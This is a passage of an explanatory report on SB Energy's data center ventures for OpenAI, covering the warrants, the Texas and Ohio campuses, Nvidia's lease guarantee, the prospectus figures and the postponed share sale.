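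SB Energy had until then mainly built solar farms and battery storage. Crusoe's chief executive put the typical cost of a data center without chips at $9–11 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, 1.2 GW would cost about $11–13 billion, and the new $1 billion would cover less than a tenth of it. SB Energy therefore had to borrow most of the money, relying on OpenAI's lease to persuade lenders.

### Why SB Energy gave its tenant warrants

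SB Energy also issued OpenAI about 4 million warrants in return for signing as a tenant. Warrants are rights to obtain a company's shares later on terms fixed in advance. Landlords of shops and offices often offer similar incentives to attract an important tenant, such as free months of rent or money for fittings. OpenAI's signature was very valuable to SB Energy, which had no data center revenue and needed an anchor tenant to borrow against. Issuing warrants let SB Energy pay for it without spending cash.

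OpenAI gains the right to use about 1.73 million of the warrants when SB Energy's share sale closes, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* (2026). It gains the right to use the rest as SB Energy's market value passes set levels. That gives OpenAI a reason to help its landlord succeed. SB Energy has postponed the share sale, so OpenAI is still waiting for the first batch.

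The warrants were worth an estimated $3.6 billion when SB Energy issued them in January and $5.5 billion on June 30, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*. A warrant gains value when the underlying shares do, so the increase presumably reflects higher estimates of SB Energy's worth as it prepared to go public. The January figure was seven times what OpenAI had invested in the company, and the June figure was 11% of the $50 billion valuation that SB Energy was reportedly seeking.

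The warrants affect SB Energy's accounts in two ways:

- SB Energy carries them as a liability, because it owes them to OpenAI. When their estimated value rises, it records a loss, although no cash leaves the company.
- Once the lease begins, SB Energy will subtract the cost of the warrants from its rental revenue over the term of the lease.

Subtracting the warrants' value from revenue makes sense because the warrants are a discount on the rent. If a tenant pays $10 in rent and gets $1 back, the landlord has earned $9, whether the dollar comes back as cash or as shares. For example, $3.6 billion spread over 15 years would reduce SB Energy's reported revenue by $240 million a year. OpenAI would still pay the full rent in cash. SB Energy's other shareholders, above all SoftBank, bear the cost of the discount because each new share OpenAI receives reduces their stake in the company.

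The value may have fallen since June. SB Energy recorded a $1.2 billion loss on warrants in the first nine months of 2026, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), an automated summary of a November filing. If OpenAI's warrants account for all of that loss, they were worth about $4.8 billion at the end of September.

The arrangement also ties the two companies' fortunes together. SB Energy's prospectus calls the company "substantially dependent" on OpenAI, according to *SoftBank's SB Energy Files for IPO, But OpenAI Dependence Emerges* (International Business Times, 2026). If OpenAI could not pay its rent, SB Energy's shares would fall, and OpenAI's warrants would lose value just when it most needed the money.

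### Construction and power at Milam County

Milam County is the only SoftBank site where construction of a large data center for OpenAI has begun. When the partners signed the lease in January, they expected the first buildings to enter service in 2026, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and SoftBank Invest $1 Billion in SB Energy*. On November 19 SB Energy still had no data center capacity running. It expected its first lease revenue to come from Cosmos in late 2026, so Milam County will probably miss its 2026 date.

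SB Energy now gives the size of the Milam County campus as 753 MW of IT power. This is probably not a large cut from the earlier figure of 1.2 GW, which most likely measured the same campus's total power. The IT share would be 63%, close to the 69% at Abilene, where 824 MW of a 1.2 GW total reaches the computers.

The plan is to power the campus with new solar farms and batteries, according to pv magazine USA (2026). Private lines would carry the electricity directly there, avoiding some of the bottlenecks on the public grid. But a data center runs day and night, and solar farms in Texas average roughly a quarter of their maximum output, so a steady 1.2 GW would take nearly 5 GW of panels and many batteries. SB Energy's entire separate power business totals 5.5 GW, including projects it has contracted but not finished. The campus will probably need another source of power too, at least at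 first.

### Talks over OpenAI's own chips

OpenAI may use part of the campus for Jalapeño, a chip it designed with Broadcom for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users. OpenAI hopes the chip will lower its costs and reduce its reliance on Nvidia. At the start of December 2026, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* reported that OpenAI and SB Energy were in talks over about 300 MW of these chips.

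*OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips* (Faisal, 2026) places the chips at a 1.2 GW site near Austin with two planned buildings of about 300 MW and 450 MW. Their combined 750 MW is almost exactly SB Energy's figure for Milam County. The site is therefore almost certainly the one in Milam County, and the chips would fill space OpenAI has already leased rather than add to its capacity.

The data center appears to be a long way from running. According to Sina Finance's *OpenAI 商谈将其"Jalapeño"AI 芯片部署至* (2026), Jalapeño will not ship in large quantities until late 2027, and SB Energy is still trying to borrow billions of dollars for construction at interest rates in the high teens, although the parties had not settled on a final rate. Lenders charge that much only when they see a serious risk of not being repaid. Repayment here would depend on a tenant that will reportedly burn about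 $45 billion this year and on a chip that nobody has yet used at this scale. Broadcom considered supporting the credit, which would presumably lower the rate, but its current role is unclear.

All of this comes from unnamed people. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and none of the three companies involved immediately commented.

### Cosmos, Scurry County and Borden County

SB Energy's first working data center will probably be a much smaller one, the Cosmos Technology Campus in Austin, Travis County. An SB Energy company bought the site, a former 3M office and laboratory complex that had been empty since 2019, in March 2026. The first phase will have about 50 MW of IT power. A SoftBank affiliate, not OpenAI, has leased it for 15 years at a total rent of about $2.5 billion, or $167 million a year.

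SB Energy financed the building with high-yield bonds, which pay more interest than investment-grade debt because they carry more risk. Milbank (2026), a law firm that advised on the sale, described the tenant only as "high-quality." Since SoftBank also controls SB Energy, the developer's first data center rent will come from its parent, which gives little evidence of whether outside customers want its buildings.

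Neighbors had trouble finding out what the site was for. SB Energy's spokesperson repeatedly told Four Points News, a neighborhood outlet, that it would be a research and development center, and the city permit covers offices and laboratories. The company then called it a data center dozens of times in the prospectus, Haaland reported. A site can be used for both. Graphcore, a chip company that SoftBank owns, has put its American engineering headquarters there.

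SB Energy lists two more campuses in West Texas, one of about 900 MW in Scurry County and one of about 840 MW in Borden County. It names no tenant for either and does not describe them as under construction. In its filing, SB Energy reports 8.8 IT-GW under contract, all of it at Cosmos, Milam County and Pike County.

| Site | Planned size | Customer | Status, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lordstown, Ohio | Factory and showroom | None reported for a data center | Construction visible; factory expansion due in 2027 |
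| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW, or 753 MW of IT power | OpenAI | Under construction; nothing running |
| Cosmos, Travis County, Texas | 50 MW of IT power in the first phase | SoftBank | Under construction; first rent expected in late 2026 |
| Scurry County, Texas | About 900 MW | None reported | Announced |
| Borden County, Texas | About 840 MW | None reported | Announced |

### The forecast of 1.5 gigawatts

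The partners gave Lordstown and Milam County 18 months to reach 1.5 GW, a period that ends in late March 2027. With less than four months left, neither site has a data center running.

Even when finished, the Milam County campus would supply only 1.2 GW, and the other 300 MW would have to come from Lordstown, where the company has promised not to run a working data center. The Milam County campus is also unlikely to be finished by then, since SB Energy is still negotiating the loan for one of its two buildings. The partners said only that the sites "could" reach 1.5 GW, but SB Energy still says on its website that it expects to deliver "multi-gigawatts of data centers by 2027," although it has only 0.8 IT-GW under construction.

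## Pike County, Ohio: the 8-gigawatt lease and the delayed share sale

SB Energy's biggest project is in Pike County, southern Ohio, on and around a former uranium enrichment site near Piketon. OpenAI has leased about 8 GW of IT power there, nearly ten times what the whole Abilene campus supplies. By mid-November 2026, SB Energy was starting to grade a small part of the land and had not begun any buildings.

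### A $33 billion power plant

The Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant enriched uranium for the American military and nuclear power stations for decades, and cleanup of its contamination continues. In February 2026 SB Energy announced a 9.2 GW gas-fired power plant for the area, estimated to cost $33 billion, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank-Backed Firm to File for IPO on Data Center Ambition* (2026). On March 20 American and foreign officials broke ground on a 10 GW data center campus at the old uranium plant.

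Reports differ on who is behind the power plant. SiliconANGLE describes it as a project of SB Energy and OpenAI. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings*, the US government owns it and Japan is financing it under a recent trade deal. SB Energy's budget supports the second account. According to Quartr, the company expects to spend about $176 billion over six years, $173 billion of it on data centers, which leaves too little to pay for the $33 billion plant. Japan's financing therefore spares SB Energy a cost equal to almost a fifth of its data center budget.

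### Why the campus is both 10 GW and 8 GW

The developers plan to generate at least 10 GW. About 8 GW of that would reach the computers, and the other 2 GW would go to cooling and electrical losses. Nvidia (2026), which will supply the chips, gave the 10 GW and 8 GW figures when it announced its part in the project on August 17.

That 80% ratio is higher than Abilene's 69% and Milam County's 63%. At Abilene's ratio, 10 GW would support only 6.9 IT-GW, so the developers will have to waste less power or obtain more. They may be planning to obtain more. *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026) reports that state permit files describe a gas plant of up to 1.77 GW in the county. If that plant is separate from the 9.2 GW one, the two would generate about 11 GW.

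### What the site still needs

In March, officials presented the campus as a project on federal land. In June, local reporter Forster (2026) revealed in *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* that SB Energy had also applied to build on private land. According to Salley, the company has since confirmed in the prospectus for its share sale that most of the buildings will be outside the federal property.

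| Still needed | Plan | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to disturb streams and wetlands | Permits from Ohio's environmental agency and the US Army Corps of Engineers | Corps permit delayed; SB Energy has redrawn the site |
| Power plant | 9.2 GW of gas generation | Announced |
| Gas supply | 33-mile pipeline | Proposed |
| Power lines | 765-kilovolt lines and four substations, for at least $4.2 billion | Planned with the utility AEP Ohio |

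SB Energy expects to start building the first 800 MW before the end of 2026 and to bring it online in phases from 2028. This capacity can largely use AEP's existing equipment, so it does not have to wait for the new plant. The rest of the campus depends on that plant, and the turbines could take the longest to obtain. Generating 9.2 GW would require more than 20 large turbines of roughly 400 MW each. Crusoe faced waits of up to seven years for such turbines when it planned Abilene. An order placed in early 2026 with a seven-year wait would arrive in 2033, a year after the developers expect to finish the campus. Their schedule is therefore realistic only if someone has already secured earlier delivery.

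The pipeline is another risk. It would be about twice as long as the one delaying Project Jupiter in New Mexico, although the Ohio project has much stronger government support.

### Local objections and the answers to them

In August people close to the deal told Reuters that local opposition was unlikely to delay construction, because Ohio's government wanted the jobs. The first known delay came in late September, when the federal Permitting Council, which coordinates approvals for large projects, said that the Army Corps permit would be late because SB Energy had changed the project area to avoid a cultural site. *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* (Forster, 2026) reported that the area in the state application had shrunk from more than 1,000 acres to less than 500.

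SB Energy did not answer Forster's questions about the cultural sites. It said it removed the land for several reasons, including to keep the development in one piece. It also said that the application did not cover every part of the project and that it still planned 10 GW. If so, the company will need to find room, and probably permits, for the remaining buildings elsewhere in the county.

Proposed data centers often raise worries about electricity bills and water. OpenAI says the project will pay for its own power lines instead of passing the cost to Ohio households. It also says that the project, once running, will use about as much water as an office building because the cooling system recirculates its water. OpenAI has agreed to publish a yearly report on hiring, water and energy, which would give residents some means of checking these promises.

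Federal officials have mainly promoted the investment and the jobs. In Cincinnati in October, Tim Walsh, an assistant energy secretary, made the case for the power plant and campus (Steffen, 2026, *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*). The Department of Energy estimated in March that construction would employ more than 10,000 people over four years. OpenAI later put the figure at 35,000 over six years. Both expect 2,000 to 2,500 permanent jobs, so most of the jobs would end in about 2032.

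OpenAI and SB Energy have also promised $80 million for the community, which is less than the finished campus would earn in two days of rent, according to the estimate below.

### Seventeen leases

OpenAI signed 17 leases for the campus, one for each building, and each runs for 20 years. Nine buildings have a combined 4,248 MW of IT power and the other eight have 3,776 MW, for a total of 8,024 MW. The average is 472 MW per building, more than four times the IT power of a building at Abilene.

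The first nine buildings should open between 2028 and 2030, according to 정 (2026) in *엔비디아·오픈AI 등에 업은 SB에너지, 美 나스닥 상장 추진*. OpenAI starts paying rent on each building only when it is ready, so it will owe no rent before 2028.

SB Energy, the landlord, agreed to each lease "if and only if" Nvidia guaranteed it, according to the contract Nvidia published. Lenders had already balked at OpenAI's heavy losses in 2025, and leases backed only by OpenAI were unlikely to raise tens of billions of dollars.

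### How Nvidia's guarantee works

Nvidia gave a residual value guarantee. If OpenAI stopped paying and a finished building was worth less than an agreed minimum, Nvidia would cover the shortfall. Car leasing companies use the same kind of guarantee to protect themselves against a fall in used car prices.

According to Nvidia's quarterly report of August 26 (Nvidia, 2026), the guarantee covers the first 4.25 IT-GW and is capped at $105 billion. It takes effect for each building when that building's lease begins, and the amount should fall over the 20 years. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

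Nvidia would have to act if OpenAI became insolvent, or if it missed payments and SB Energy intended to end the lease. Nvidia could first make the missed payments itself. Otherwise it could choose to:

- take over the lease, or name another company to do so
- have SB Energy look for a new tenant
- have SB Energy put the building up for sale
- let the lease end
- postpone the decision for up to a year while covering some of the building's costs.

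If a new tenant or buyer paid less than a building's guaranteed value after a default, Nvidia would make up the difference. Its guarantee is capped at an average of $11.7 billion for each of the nine buildings. If a building guaranteed for that amount sold for $7 billion, Nvidia would owe about $4.7 billion before adjustments such as insurance payments, though the exact formula is confidential. OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia for any such loss, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were bankrupt.

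The guarantee is capped at $105 billion for 4.25 IT-GW, which averages about $25 billion per IT-GW. SB Energy plans to spend about $20 billion per IT-GW on data centers across its 8.8 IT-GW of contracts. The cap is probably higher than the construction cost because it also covers power and transmission costs.

### What lenders gain

With the guarantee, lenders can rely partly on Nvidia's credit instead of OpenAI's, which should make borrowing much cheaper. Nvidia made a profit of $118 billion in the six months to July 2026, more than it could ever owe under the guarantee. Lenders have reportedly asked for interest in the high teens on part of the Milam County campus, which has no such guarantee. At 18%, a loan covering 70% of a $20 billion project would cost $2.5 billion a year in interest, nearly as much as the expected rent in Ohio.

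Lenders still bear the construction risk, because Nvidia owes nothing on a building until it is ready for use. If SB Energy ran out of money halfway through construction, or put up a building but had no electricity for it, the guarantee would probably not protect the lenders.

OpenAI would be most likely to default in a slump in demand for AI, when new tenants would be scarce and buildings cheap. Nvidia would then owe a large sum just as its chip sales were falling. It could probably still pay, but lenders would be relying on a much weaker company than the one that signed.

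### Why Nvidia agreed, and why the figure fell

In return for the guarantee, the site must use Nvidia's equipment for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions. That largely excludes chips from rivals such as AMD, as well as OpenAI's own Jalapeño chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the first 4.25 IT-GW could bring the company as much as $200 billion in revenue, according to Rooprai and Bautzer in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue after the direct cost of its products. If that margin holds, $200 billion in sales would yield about $150 billion, well above the most Nvidia could lose on the guarantee. The deal looks good for Nvidia, provided OpenAI can pay for the chips.

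Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% in one morning in July when the Wall Street Journal reported that the company might guarantee $250 billion, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026). After investors complained about the risk, the planned guarantee had fallen below $120 billion by August 14, according to Reuters' *Nvidia scales back funding guarantee for Ohio OpenAI data center, WSJ reports* (2026). Three days later, the companies signed a deal with a $105 billion guarantee.

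The $250 billion would have covered the whole campus, at about $31 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity. Nvidia cut the amount per gigawatt by only about a fifth, and most of the rest of the reduction came from leaving out nearly half the campus.

Nvidia may guarantee the other 3.75 IT-GW later, but does not have to. If it declines, OpenAI must find another guarantor, SiliconANGLE reports, citing the prospectus. SB Energy counts the eight buildings that make up this capacity as contracted, but they are much less certain than the first nine because few companies could give a guarantee of that size.

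### Whether Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion or $3 billion

Nvidia also agreed to buy $3 billion of shares in SB Energy in two equal parts, according to the prospectus. Nvidia's August announcement mentioned only the first $1.5 billion, while some reports gave the full amount.

One part of Nvidia's investment is a prepaid forward, in which the buyer pays in advance for shares that it will receive later. Nvidia signed it on August 17, according to SentiSense's *SB Energy files for IPO backed by Nvidia's $3 billion investment*. The other part is a private purchase at the public offering price. Nvidia will make that purchase only when SB Energy sells shares to the public, so the postponement of the share sale has held up half of the investment. TechRepublic reports that one of the deals gives Nvidia a 10% discount, presumably the forward, since the other is at the full price.

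### What the prospectus shows

SB Energy published its prospectus at the start of September. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $139 million, up 66% from a year earlier, and nearly all of it came from solar power and batteries, according to Reuters' *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026). Growth then slowed, and revenue for the first nine months was up only 8%, according to Quartr's figures.

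SB Energy's reported loss came mainly from OpenAI's warrants. It was $3.2 billion for the first half but only $1.9 billion for the first nine months, apparently because the warrants' value fell. Excluding the warrants, share-based pay and other non-cash items, the nine-month loss was $117 million. The company's ordinary business therefore loses far less than the reported total, though it is also tiny compared with what the company plans to build.

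The prospectus put the backlog, the revenue due from signed contracts, at about $430 billion. By November 19 it was $439 billion. OpenAI accounted for more than 99% of the 8.8 gigawatts of IT capacity under contract, none of which was running yet.

If nearly all the backlog comes from Ohio, and the rent is steady for 20 years at full capacity, OpenAI would pay about $2.7 billion a year for each gigawatt of IT capacity ($430 billion ÷ 8 GW ÷ 20 years). If OpenAI pays a similar rate in Milam County, the figure is nearer $2.5 billion. At $2.7 billion, the full Ohio campus would earn about $21.5 billion a year, a hundred times SB Energy's total revenue in 2025. That rent would cover the construction cost in a little over seven years, before interest and running costs.

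That is the strongest part of the company's case to investors. SB Energy has long contracts, a famous tenant and a guarantee from one of the world's most profitable companies, at a time when land and electricity are scarce. But the backlog becomes revenue only if SB Energy finishes the buildings and OpenAI can keep paying for two decades.

Axios (2026) pointed to SB Energy's inexperience at running data centers and described the company as "awash in a sea of circular financing," meaning that money moves among the same few companies. Nvidia invests in SB Energy and guarantees OpenAI's leases, and OpenAI fills the buildings with Nvidia's chips. SoftBank controls SB Energy, the landlord, and owns part of OpenAI, the tenant. Huang denied that the deal was circular, saying that Nvidia was using its size and long-term view to secure sites. His argument would be more convincing if an outside investor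 had put up a large share of the money.

### The share sale slips

SB Energy announced in May that it would file confidentially for a public share sale. By the time it published the prospectus, it reportedly hoped to raise $5–7 billion as early as September. It filed an amended version on September 21, which left little chance of a sale before October. Insider Monkey's *Nvidia Backed SB Energy’s $50 Billion Valuation Push* described Wall Street resistance to the price.

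SB Energy did not go public in October either. On October 22, The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reported that the company might wait until December or the following year. Investors were losing interest in data center companies, according to 金融界's *手握4300亿美元远期合同仍难打动投资者！软银旗下SB Energy考虑推迟IPO，600亿美元估值遇冷* (2026). Yields on some of CoreWeave's bonds had jumped, meaning lenders saw more risk in the business, and the Australian cloud company Firmus had withdrawn its own share sale. SB Energy remained private, but it updated its filing on November 19, so it still appears to want a sale.

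The delay matters because the share sale is meant to supply part of the equity for the Ohio project. People with knowledge of the plans told Reuters in August that SB Energy would first settle how much equity would come from the share sale and SoftBank, then arrange loans and bonds. At $20 billion per IT-GW, the first 4.25 IT-GW would cost about $85 billion. If lenders wanted 10% of that as equity, SB Energy would need $8.5 billion, roughly what the share sale and Nvidia's $3 billion could provide. Without that money, SoftBank would have to put in more or construction would have to wait.

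SB Energy had about $1 billion of freely available cash at the end of September, and $1.2 billion of debt due within a year. The first 800 MW alone would cost about $13–16 billion at the same rate, depending on whether the figure refers to total or IT power. The company can start work on that phase in December as promised, but it will need outside funding to complete much of it.
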